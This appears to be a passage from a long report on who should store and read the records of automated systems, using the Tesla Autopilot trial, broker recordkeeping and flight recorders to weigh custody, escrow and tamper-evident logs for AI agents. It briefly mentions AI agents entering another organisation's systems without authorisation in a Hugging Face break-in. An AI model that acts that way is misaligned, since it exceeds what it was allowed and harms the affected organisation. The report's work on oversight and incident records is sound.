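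The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company without a trial, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proved. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In April 2025 Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent, but that the evidence did not show it had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy anything. The plaintiffs now had the data, three months before the trial, so she ordered Tesla to pay only the costs the delay had caused.

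It is still unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. At the trial, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. Law360 reported that the manager thought the deletion or move was probably accidental but could not explain it. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) denies any cover-up and argues that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. These statements would be consistent if somebody had removed the index entries and left the files in place, but nobody has established that.

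Once both sides had the snapshot, they disagreed about its meaning. The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. Citing the separate log data, the plaintiffs argued that the radar had picked up the parked vehicle from over 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. They faulted the car for not warning McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Tesla also points out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking.

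In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and in September the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to leave the verdict in place (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

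The ability to read the data was decisive for most of this dispute. The police stored a copy for five years without being able to open it, while Tesla had the software but looked in the wrong place. The car's automatic deletion made matters worse by leaving Tesla with the only copy that anyone could read without specialist recovery.

### How US regulators reach a broker's records

Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. US rules require them to keep records of trades for six years and most business messages for three. The firms write these records and choose where to store them, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses its Rule 17a-4 to limit their other powers over the records, mainly over who can delete or read them.

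For many years, a broker-dealer that kept its records electronically had to use write-once storage. It also had to hire an outside company that could download the records and would sign an undertaking to give regulators access. Davis Polk (2022), a law firm, notes that broker-dealers had long seen little benefit in the write-once copies. They often ran their business on one system and kept a second set of records to comply with the rule.

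In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative, which firms could use from 2023. A firm can now keep records in an ordinary system if it keeps an audit trail showing every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must "permit re-creation of the original record and interim iterations of the record", as quoted in Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022).

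The requirement to track changes applies only to records that the rules require a firm to keep. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the daily list of purchases and sales as an example. The firm must track changes to the finished list, but not every update as trades come in during the day. An investigator looking into a wrong entry might therefore see the final figure and any later correction, but not how the firm arrived at that figure.

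An audit trail also requires more trust in the firm than write-once storage does, because an administrator may be able to edit both the record and the trail, and the rule does not require the firm to give checkpoints to an outsider.

The amendments also changed the access undertaking. A firm may still use an outside company, or it can name one of its own executives, who promises to give regulators the records if the firm does not. According to Goodwin (2022), another law firm, the executive needs independent access to the records and can appoint up to three specialists to help. Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules* says the undertaking covers cases where the firm fails or cannot supply the records itself. An executive is cheaper than an outside company and probably knows the systems better, but may have lost their job or be under investigation when the SEC needs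 help.

A cloud company that stores the records can sign a different undertaking, suited to how such services work (Sidley, 2022). It essentially promises not to obstruct regulators, while the firm keeps its own access. This matters when the records are encrypted, because a provider that cannot decrypt them cannot give regulators readable copies.

None of these measures stops the firm from writing false records. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme through a registered broker-dealer, showed SEC examiners records of trades he had never made. Write-once storage would have preserved those false records unchanged. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that SEC staff had never checked his trading with an independent party, such as the central depository that records who holds US securities.

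The rule also cannot preserve messages that never reach the firm's systems. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties totaling $1.1 billion against 16 firms that had not kept employees' business messages on personal phones.

### How investigators take control of a flight recorder

Air-accident investigators can take the recorder, so they do not have to rely on an airline's promise of access. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. Its investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and must have unhampered access to the recorders. In the United States, the airline must preserve the recorders until the NTSB takes custody. METR's investigators at OpenAI had no comparable power and worked with what the company agreed to provide.

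A government laboratory then reads the recorder. If a country lacks the equipment, it can ask another for help, as South Korea did when it sent the damaged flight data recorder from Jeju Air flight 2216 to the NTSB. The airline and manufacturer still take part because investigators need their knowledge to interpret the data, but they don't hold the only copy. In US investigations, they may send technical experts but not lawyers or insurers.

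This control begins only after the accident, which was too late for the overwritten cockpit audio of Alaska Airlines flight 1282.

US law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio, so the agency instead releases a written transcript of the parts it considers relevant. A party to a lawsuit can obtain the audio only if a judge examines it in private and decides that the public transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict who may hear it and for what purpose.

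Pilots are constantly recorded at work, and these limits are meant to assure them that the audio will be used for safety rather than for discipline or publicity. The limits also spare families from hearing a relative's last words on the news. But they mean that outsiders have to trust the investigators' transcript, including their judgement about an unclear word or an unexplained noise.

Annex 13 allows disclosure if its benefit outweighs the likely harm to present and future investigations. In 2015 a Scottish court applied such a test and ordered Britain's investigators to give prosecutors the recorder data from a helicopter crash that killed four people off Shetland. The order did not make the recording public.

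Investigators can disagree about what a recording means even when it is in official custody. After EgyptAir flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, killing all 217 people on board, US and Egyptian investigators studied the same recordings. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but did not determine why he made them. The Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. Both sides had the data and could test each other's explanation in detail, but they never agreed.

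### Would outside custody have changed the outcome?

An outside custodian can take over storage and decide who reads or deletes the records, but it seldom controls how someone else's system writes them.

| | Who or what writes | Who stores | Who can read | Who can delete | Who interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Branch counters; sometimes Fujitsu staff | Fujitsu | Fujitsu; the Post Office on request | Fujitsu | Fujitsu and the Post Office, until the litigation |
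| Tesla | The car | Tesla; the police held the car's computer | Tesla; the plaintiffs' experts from 2024 | Tesla; the car's own software | Both sides |
| Broker-dealers | The firm | The firm or a storage company | The firm and regulators | The firm, but only after the set period or with an audit trail | The firm and regulators |
| Flight recorders | The aircraft | The airline, then investigators | Investigators and their technical advisers | The recording loop, until somebody cuts its power | Investigators, with advice from the airline and manufacturer |

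If a neutral party had held a copy of Horizon's archive, the subpostmasters' experts could have requested the fuller data that settled the Lepton dispute without the Post Office's permission, and they could have done so years before the litigation. But the copy would have contained the same false entries, and a transaction that Fujitsu inserted at a branch counter would still have looked like the subpostmaster's.

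A record from another source could have exposed some of these errors. For a card payment or a bank deposit, the bank's entry would show whether the money moved once or twice. An automatic log of every remote change, held where Fujitsu could not edit it, would have exposed the false user names. Cash is harder to check, because the only evidence of what was in the till may be the subpostmaster's own count. But an investigator with Fujitsu's list of known errors could at least have asked whether a bug explained the shortfall.

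Outside custody would probably have made more difference in the Tesla case, because both sides relied on what the cameras had captured and the problem was getting access to it. If the car had sent a second copy of the snapshot to a neutral archive, along with the software to read it, the family could have seen it in 2019 instead of October 2024.

A neutral copy of the data might have helped Tesla as well. Tesla argues that the evidence about its handling of the data was irrelevant and turned the jury against it. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. With a neutral copy, the jurors would still have had to decide how much to blame the car for those last few seconds, but they would have had no missing file to hold against Tesla.

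## Who should hold an AI agent's records, and who may read them?

A neutral archive for crash data like Tesla's would need somebody to pay for storing the data from every crash and to protect it from thieves. An agent's log is harder to hand over, because it can contain invoices, private emails and passwords. For most firms, it is probably best to divide custody. The operator keeps the content, an outside witness keeps checkpoints, and for actions that could do serious harm, another party also stores an encrypted copy that it cannot read.

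### Six possible custodians

| Custodian | Motive to alter records | Ability to interpret them | Secrets newly exposed | Main cost | Harm if breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Strong if its agent did harm | Good for the business, limited for the model | None | Ordinary storage | Its own and its customers' secrets |
| Developer | Strong if the model is at fault | Good for the model, limited for the business | Anything the model never received, such as approvals | Storage for many operators | Many operators' secrets at once |
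| Customer | Strong in a dispute, though a signature would reveal changes | Good for its own dealings | Few, if it gets only its own records | Keeping receipts | One customer's records |
| Independent custodian | Weak, unless it fears losing the operator's business | Poor without help | The whole log, unless encrypted | Fees and security | Many firms' secrets |
| Regulator | Weak, unless its own supervision is in question | Depends on its staff | The whole log, to the state | Public money | A whole industry's secrets |
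| Investigator with access on demand | Weak | Good, with specialists and the operator's help | What the case needs | High for each case | The records of one case |

The operator is the obvious choice to hold the records for everyday use. It already has the content, so no one else has to see confidential information, and its staff know what invoice 2217 was for. The operator's copy may be enough when a dispute is internal, or when a bank or another outsider has its own record of the action. Storage costs little. A programming agent that writes 230 MB a day produces about 84 GB in a year, which would cost less than $2 a month to keep at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month.

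A developer is better placed to notice a fault that affects many firms. If the same trick in an invoice misleads agents at forty companies, each company sees one odd payment, while the developer can compare forty model calls. Ezell and colleagues note that rerunning an incident may require the same model version and surrounding software, which outsiders usually lack. However, OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers choose not to have their data stored by default, so the developer may have nothing to show an investigator for those customers.

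Customers and others who deal with the operator have a strong reason to keep records that protect them. The firm could send the timber supplier a signed receipt for each payment, so that a later edit to the log would contradict a document the firm does not control. *aiAuthZ* produces a related kind of receipt for each instruction it accepts, a QR code containing the user's identity, a message number, a hash of the text and an authentication tag. In tests that included compression, resizing, cropping and screenshots, 94% of the codes could still be verified. None of the 25 codes made with a wrong key passed verification.

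These receipts would not convince a supplier who distrusts the firm, because the firm's gateway holds the secret key that produces the tags and could forge one. Sai Varun Kodathala, who built the system, acknowledges this and recommends public-key signatures where the operator may be under suspicion.

An independent custodian suits parties who distrust each other or fear that the operator will go bankrupt. It has no stake in which account the clerk approved, but it may want to keep the operator as a client. The contract could therefore require the other side's consent before the operator replaces the custodian.

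The case for a regulator is strongest when an agent's failure could endanger the public, for example in a hospital or a power grid. A regulator can compel firms to supply records and can compare failures across an industry. But people may report less to a body that can punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compares those run by regulators with those run by other government agencies.

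The body that collects reports can be separate from the one that punishes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes how he strayed into controlled airspace after mishearing an instruction. He reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which runs the system, protected his identity and has no power to punish pilots. Because he filed promptly, he received limited immunity from the regulator. A regulator can also leave records with the companies it oversees and reserve a right to read them, as the US securities regulator does with brokers' trading records.

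Giving an investigator access on demand exposes the fewest secrets, because no outsider copies the log until something has gone wrong. This suits rare, serious incidents if the records still exist and the investigator has a legal right to them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no such right and depended on what OpenAI agreed to provide.

### Content with the operator, checkpoints with a witness

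Splitting custody lets the operator keep its records private without leaving it free to rewrite them. Suppose the accounts department's firm sends a witness a checkpoint every hour. At 200 bytes each, a year of checkpoints takes up less than 2 MB and contains no information about any invoice.

When the supplier complains, the firm shows it the approval record and a proof that the record belongs to the log. If both match the witness's checkpoint from the day of the payment, the firm can't have invented or edited the approval after the complaint.

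The harness may still have recorded a false approval. The firm may also be withholding a neighbouring record that would change how a reader judges the approval, such as a warning that the account number had changed.

It is a bigger problem if the firm refuses to produce the approval, because the witness can confirm that the log held, say, 41,200 records that afternoon, but not what was in them. Blockchain anchors have the same limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the supply of content and decryption keys to a separate agreement between the operator and the other parties.

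A court can order the firm to produce the record, but if the firm has lost or destroyed it, the penalty may be mild. Under US federal rules, a party that loses electronic evidence faces the harshest penalties only if it meant to deprive the other side of that evidence. In the Tesla case, where the data turned up before the trial, the judge found only negligence and awarded costs.

The witness could help more if the firm also gave it an index listing the number, time and tool name of each record. The supplier could then ask for a specific record, such as number 40,877, a call to the payment tool at 10:02, and the firm could not plausibly deny having it. But the index would also show the witness how often the firm makes payments.

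### An encrypted copy in escrow

Escrow means leaving something with an outside party that may release it only under agreed conditions. Here the firm sends the escrow holder an encrypted copy of every record. If the firm later refuses to produce a record, the supplier can ask for the copy to be opened.

The firm must not be the only party able to decrypt the copy, and no outsider should be able to decrypt it alone. One solution is to divide the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The firm, its auditor and an arbitration body could each hold one share.

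Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The software treats the key as a number and chooses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each party receives one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the slope is 5, the line is

*y* = 7 + 5*x*

and the shares are the points (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Anybody with two points can draw the line and read off the 7. A single point fits a line through every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers, and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so one share reveals nothing about the key.

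The auditor and the arbitration body can therefore open the copy without the firm's consent. The agreement should state when they may do so, for example after a court order or when the firm has ignored a request for 30 days. It should also limit them to the records in dispute. The firm can make this possible by giving each record its own key and encrypting those keys with the escrow key. The share holders then decrypt the keys to the disputed records and pass on only those keys.

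The firm might deposit files that nobody can decrypt. Regular tests would catch this if it were common. If 10% of the deposited records were unreadable, a test of 30 random ones would miss the problem about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The test would probably miss a single bad record among thousands, but the firm would have had to choose that record before anyone complained, because a checkpoint that covers the encrypted files would reveal a later swap.

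| What goes wrong | Operator holds everything | A witness also holds checkpoints | Escrow holder also has an encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm edits a record later | Nobody can tell | Readers can tell | Readers can recover the original |
| The firm refuses to produce a record | A court can order it to | A court also knows how many records existed | Two share holders can open the copy |
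| The firm loses its log | The records are gone | Readers can prove the loss | The copy survives |
| The harness never recorded the event | Readers see no gap | Readers see no gap | Readers see no gap |
| A thief breaks into the outside party | There is none | The thief gets hashes | The thief gets text that needs two shares to decrypt |

Escrow is probably excessive for an agent that sorts office files. It makes more sense where a missing record could leave someone with a large loss and no way to prove it.

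### Showing three records out of a thousand

Even an honest operator has reasons not to share its whole log. The supplier needs to see the record of one payment, but nearby records may concern other suppliers' prices or an employee's sick pay. Selective disclosure lets a reader check a few records against the checkpoint without seeing the others.

The Agent Flight Recorder does this with a hierarchy of keys. It computes a key *K*ₜ for each batch *t* from a master secret, and from that a key for each event *i* in the batch:

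*K*ₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, event number)

HKDF is a standard function that derives a new key from an old one and a label, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. An auditor who is investigating three events receives three event keys and can't work out any others from them. For each event, the auditor:

1. decrypts the text;
2. hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the event's record;
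3. uses a short proof to check that this record belongs to the batch behind the published root.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works for a cooperative audit but not when someone compels the operator to surrender the higher keys. A court that obtains a batch key can read every event in that batch (100 by default), and one that obtains the master secret can read the entire log. As future work, the researchers suggest a proof that an event complied with a policy, without revealing the event's content.

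Selective disclosure also makes it easier for an operator to show only flattering records. The Agent Flight Recorder helps a little because it leaves the tool name, time and sequence number unencrypted. A reader who receives these for the whole period can choose which events to open instead of accepting the operator's selection.

### Erasing a record by destroying its key

Some text has to be erased, such as a customer's medical details that an agent copied into an email. Destroying the text's encryption key works for locked storage, and it also makes backups and escrowed copies unreadable if they use the same key.

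People often call this crypto-erasure. *aiAuthZ* uses the term for redacting old records, which clears the encrypted text but destroys no key. A single master key protects all the encrypted text and stays in use, so someone who obtains it and finds an old backup can still read the supposedly erased text. Destroying the master key would prevent this, but it would also make every other record unreadable.

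The Agent Flight Recorder has a key for each event. Destroying a key achieves nothing while the master secret exists, because the software can compute the same key again.

To erase one record by destroying its key, the operator must give each record its own random key that nobody can derive from anything else. A million such keys, at 32 bytes each, take up only 32 MB. Finding every copy of a key is harder. If a backup includes the key, the record isn't erased until that backup is gone. The escrow holder must also delete its encrypted copy of the key, so the firm cannot get rid of evidence by erasing records on its own.

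After a short text is deleted, someone can still test guesses about it against the leftover hash. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and destroying that value along with the key. The remaining entry may still show who used which tool and when, so the operator may eventually have to erase some of that too.

### When a court forbids deletion

Destroying an encryption key can be a legal duty, but it can become destruction of evidence once a lawsuit is expected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary, and often gives people a right to have it erased. A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States, however, must preserve relevant records. The EU regulation exempts data needed for legal claims from the right of erasure, but someone still has to decide which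 data qualify.

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how broad an order to preserve logs can be. The plaintiffs, The New York Times and other news organisations, wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves.

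OpenAI (2025) objected to the order to preserve user data on 3 June, citing its users' privacy. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein refused later that month to reconsider the order. He thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the deleted conversations might be the most relevant ones, and nobody could check this without keeping them.

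The general duty lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed in October, ended it as of 26 September, though OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and a continuing duty to preserve the outputs of certain agreed accounts. In a 22 October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the newspaper was still demanding that it keep a set of user data from April to September.

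The parties then disputed who could read the logs. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million anonymised logs. She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had given enough weight to privacy (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). The court was still issuing orders in the wider case in October 2026, according to a list of filings in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

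An operator of AI agents can prepare for such an order by making its log easy to divide. If every record carries a customer number, a region and a tool name, and has its own key, the operator can offer to suspend deletion for only the relevant records. A court may still require it to keep everything, as one did with ChatGPT.

An agent's log is also harder to anonymise than many conversations, because the details that identify people can be the evidence. In the dispute over invoice 2217, the supplier's lawyers would need the real account number, which identifies somebody, so a court would have to protect it by restricting who may read the record.

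### Access and custody in the current proposals

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. Contributors included Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the exchange would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish guidance. No single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings.

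Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that enters another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would have to report it even if the agent believed the target was simulated, so the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified whatever the agents believed.

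| Deadline in the draft | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour limit, and Axios reports the others. Members would also preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. The company whose agent caused the incident would thus keep its own logs and send SAFE a report about them. The logs would be only as reliable as that company's controls, unless an outside party also held checkpoints.

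Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the flight recorder, and that cybersecurity experts should get access to it after an accident. Access would help investigators, but the harness, unlike an aircraft's recorder, is part of the system under investigation. NASA's reporting system, which inspired SAFE, isn't a close match either, because it relies on written accounts from pilots and others and leaves the reading of recorders after accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board.

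SAFE would also lack two features that encouraged Accascina to report his mistake. Axios notes that the draft offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. A company may therefore worry that a frank report and the evidence it must preserve will be used in a lawsuit. Accascina adds that no public body would have NASA's role, since governments would take part only as observers. He wants reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company concerned cannot decide alone. SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) listed cloud and hosting companies among its intended members.

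Ezell and colleagues likewise would give investigators access to logs but not custody of them. They recommend that developers and operators store complete logs for a default period, extend that period if an incident needs investigation, and share the logs with investigators on request. A public incident report would contain only redacted logs or the parts that aren't sensitive. They also suggest a longer default period for agents that could do more harm, such as those that can use someone's accounts to buy things.

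That last suggestion matters because neither an extension nor SAFE's duty to preserve evidence can restore logs the firm deleted before anyone complained. Ezell and colleagues would also restrict which customers can opt out of storage, which might reduce misuse but would leave more businesses' secrets with the developer.

The two largest recent promises concern outside evaluators rather than files. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator's access may be better than an investigator's because it begins before anything goes wrong, but the company can still revoke it.

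To have custody, the evaluators would need to hold something the company cannot take back. A full copy of the logs would expose customers' secrets to another organisation, but a daily checkpoint would not. If an evaluator had stored each day's checkpoint outside OpenAI in July, the investigators who arrived at the end of the month could have checked whether anyone had changed the transcripts after each checkpoint was taken.

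## Why did other industries make recorders compulsory so late?

Anthropic and OpenAI promised voluntarily to embed outside evaluators, and either company can change its mind. A law is harder to back out of, but other industries usually took five to fifteen years to go from the first official call for a recorder to requiring one in new equipment. For cars it took about 25. In the 1940s the delay was mainly because recorders were scarce and unproven. Since then, slow rule-making and the cost of replacing old equipment seem to have caused more of it.

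### What "late" is measured against

How late a rule was depends heavily on whether the delay is counted from the first working device, the first official call for it, or the disaster it might have helped to explain. Mechanical recorders were logging the speed of locomotives in the 1890s, so the US rule that took effect in 1995 was about a century late if the count starts from the first working device. But those machines recorded little except speed. An official call is usually a fairer starting point, because by then a public body had decided that the recorder was worth having.

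| Recorder | Workable device | First official call | Disaster or near miss | Rule adopted | First compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data, US | 1953, with crash protection | Early 1940s | Several airline crashes, early 1940s | 1957 | July 1958 |
| Cockpit audio, US | 1958 | About 1960 | None identified | Between 1960 and 1966 | July 1966 |
| 25 hours of cockpit audio, US | By 2021 | October 2018 | San Francisco near miss, 2017 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
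| Ships, worldwide | By 1997 | November 1997 | Sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, 1994 | December 2000 | July 2002 |
| Trains, US | 1890s, for speed | June 1988 at the latest | Collision at Chase, Maryland, 1987 | July 1993 | May 1995 |
| Cars, EU | 1974 | 1997, in the US | None | November 2019 | July 2022 |
| Securities trading, US | 1990s, for single markets | May 2010 | "Flash crash", May 2010 | July 2012 | July 2024, in full |

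The ship dates refer to the International Maritime Organization's 1997 performance standards and its later changes to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. The train dates refer to the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 1988, in which Congress ordered a rule, and the Federal Railroad Administration's 1993 rule. The car dates refer to an NTSB recommendation and EU Regulation 2019/2144.

The next table gives the lags in years, rounded to the nearest year.

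| Recorder | Call to rule | Rule to first compliance | Total | Call to deadline for old equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data | 13 or more | 1 | 14 or more | 14 or more |
| Cockpit audio | Unclear | Unclear | 6 | 6 to 7 |
| 25 hours of audio | 6 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Ships | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Trains | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Cars | 22 | 3 | 25 | Never |
| Securities trading | 2 | 12 | 14 | Not applicable |

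The median total delay is seven years. Cars are the outlier, though their figure is measured from an American recommendation to a European rule. In most cases with known dates, governments spent longer deciding than they gave industry to comply. Securities trading was an exception, because the decision was quick but building the system took twelve years.

### Three attempts at one aviation rule

Engineers could record a flight long before they could make the record survive a crash. In France, François Hussenot and Paul Beaudouin built a recorder in 1939 that used a mirror to move a thin ray of light across photographic film as the aircraft's speed or altitude changed. French test centres used such recorders for decades, but they did not suit daily airline service because the film could not be reused.

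In the United States, a series of crashes in the early 1940s led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, to require a recorder. Wartime shortages delayed the device. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) reports that the board extended the deadline three times and withdrew the rule in 1944.

The Civil Aeronautics Board tried again after the war. Its *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947) describes recorders as "now available" and orders scheduled airlines to record altitude and vertical acceleration on every flight after 30 June 1948. The board exempted aircraft under 10,000 pounds, partly because the extra weight would take up a larger share of what they could carry and partly because they were too lightly built to protect the recorder in a severe crash.

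The Civil Aeronautics Board deleted its flight recorder rule on 30 June 1948. *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operation* (1948) explains that there were too few recorders and too little information about their reliability. The airlines' trade association agreed to test the available models in service, and the board planned to set a new date afterwards, but this took nine years.

The third rule, from 1957, lasted. It required airliners over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet to carry a crash-protected recorder by 1 July 1958. The recorder scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration onto metal foil.

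Despite the long wait, the early recorders were still immature. Grossi reports that airlines put most of them in the cockpit area or a wheel well, where impact and fire destroyed or badly damaged the recordings. In the 1960s regulators had the recorders moved towards the tail, a position the abandoned 1947 rule had already required. Enforcing that rule in 1948 might have exposed other weaknesses years earlier, though airlines would have paid for many recorders that failed.

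Regulators were also slow to require better recorders. A 1972 rule required more measurements, but only on the Boeing 747 and aircraft types certified after September 1969. Airlines could therefore still buy a new Boeing 737 with the foil recorder of 1957. Over three decades the NTSB and its predecessor repeatedly asked for better recorders, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes US aviation safety rules, usually answered that they cost too much. The FAA changed the rules in 1987 and 1988, after several prominent accidents.

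Two 737s with older recorders then had fatal crashes, at Colorado Springs and near Pittsburgh. The NTSB eventually blamed the rudder, but neither aircraft had recorded the rudder's position. The NTSB had urged the FAA to have airlines add control measurements to every 737 by the end of 1995. The FAA disagreed about the urgency and set a deadline of August 2001.

### Voices in the cockpit

David Warren, an Australian government scientist, thought of recording pilots' voices in 1953 while investigating a crash of the Comet, the first jet airliner. By 1958 he had a prototype that stored speech and instrument readings together. Australian officials showed little interest. The air force expected the recordings to contain more swearing than explanation, and the pilots' union objected that the device would spy on its members. British officials were more interested, and a British firm manufactured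 the device.

On 10 June 1960, a Trans Australia Airlines Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The inquiry could not establish the cause and recommended recorders for airliners. Australia then became the first country to make cockpit voice recorders compulsory. Accounts differ on when the rule took full effect, so the table uses US dates.

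The Civil Aeronautics Board had also recommended recording crews' conversation, and in 1960 an FAA study found that this was feasible despite the noise. Jets and other turbine airliners had to carry voice recorders by July 1966. The recorders had to keep only the last 30 minutes.

Two-hour recorders were on the market by 1995. In 1998 Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Both of its recorders had stopped nearly six minutes before the crash. In March 1999, US and Canadian investigators recommended that airlines fit two-hour voice recorders with backup power by 2005. The FAA agreed within ten days and promised to propose a rule by the end of the summer. It published the proposed rule in February 2005 and the final rule in 2008. The NTSB (2008) welcomed the two-hour requirement for larger airliners but regretted that existing commuter and corporate jets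 could keep 30-minute recorders.

### From two hours to 25

In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway and flew low over waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended 25-hour recorders in October 2018. Europe had already adopted a similar rule in 2015 for large aircraft built from January 2021, and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization followed in 2016.

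The FAA proposed its own rule in December 2023. A month later, a door panel came off an Alaska Airlines jet, and the jet's cockpit audio was then lost. In May 2024, Congress required 25-hour recorders on new airliners from 16 May 2025 and on existing ones within six years of the law. The FAA published its final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), in February 2026, more than eight months after new airliners had to comply. It extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft in stages that end in 2029.

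### A record of every trade

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. To explain this "flash crash", regulators had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers.

Securities regulators already had several sources of data. The SEC had long sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, which an electronic system replaced in the late 1980s. Enforcement settlements in 1996 and 2000 forced markets to build audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options. But the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as slow and prone to error. Some records had no shared field for matching them, like the emails in Zhao and colleagues' example.

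The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, though work on such a large proposal had probably begun earlier. The system would track every order across all US stock and options markets, from its arrival at a broker to its execution or cancellation. The SEC adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in July 2012. It left the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to design the system together, and approved their plan in November 2016. Brokers began reporting in stages from 2020, and the operators declared the system complete on 15 July 2024.

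| | 2016 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records or events per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first 2025 budget |
| Cost per million records or events | $3.82 | About $1.61 |

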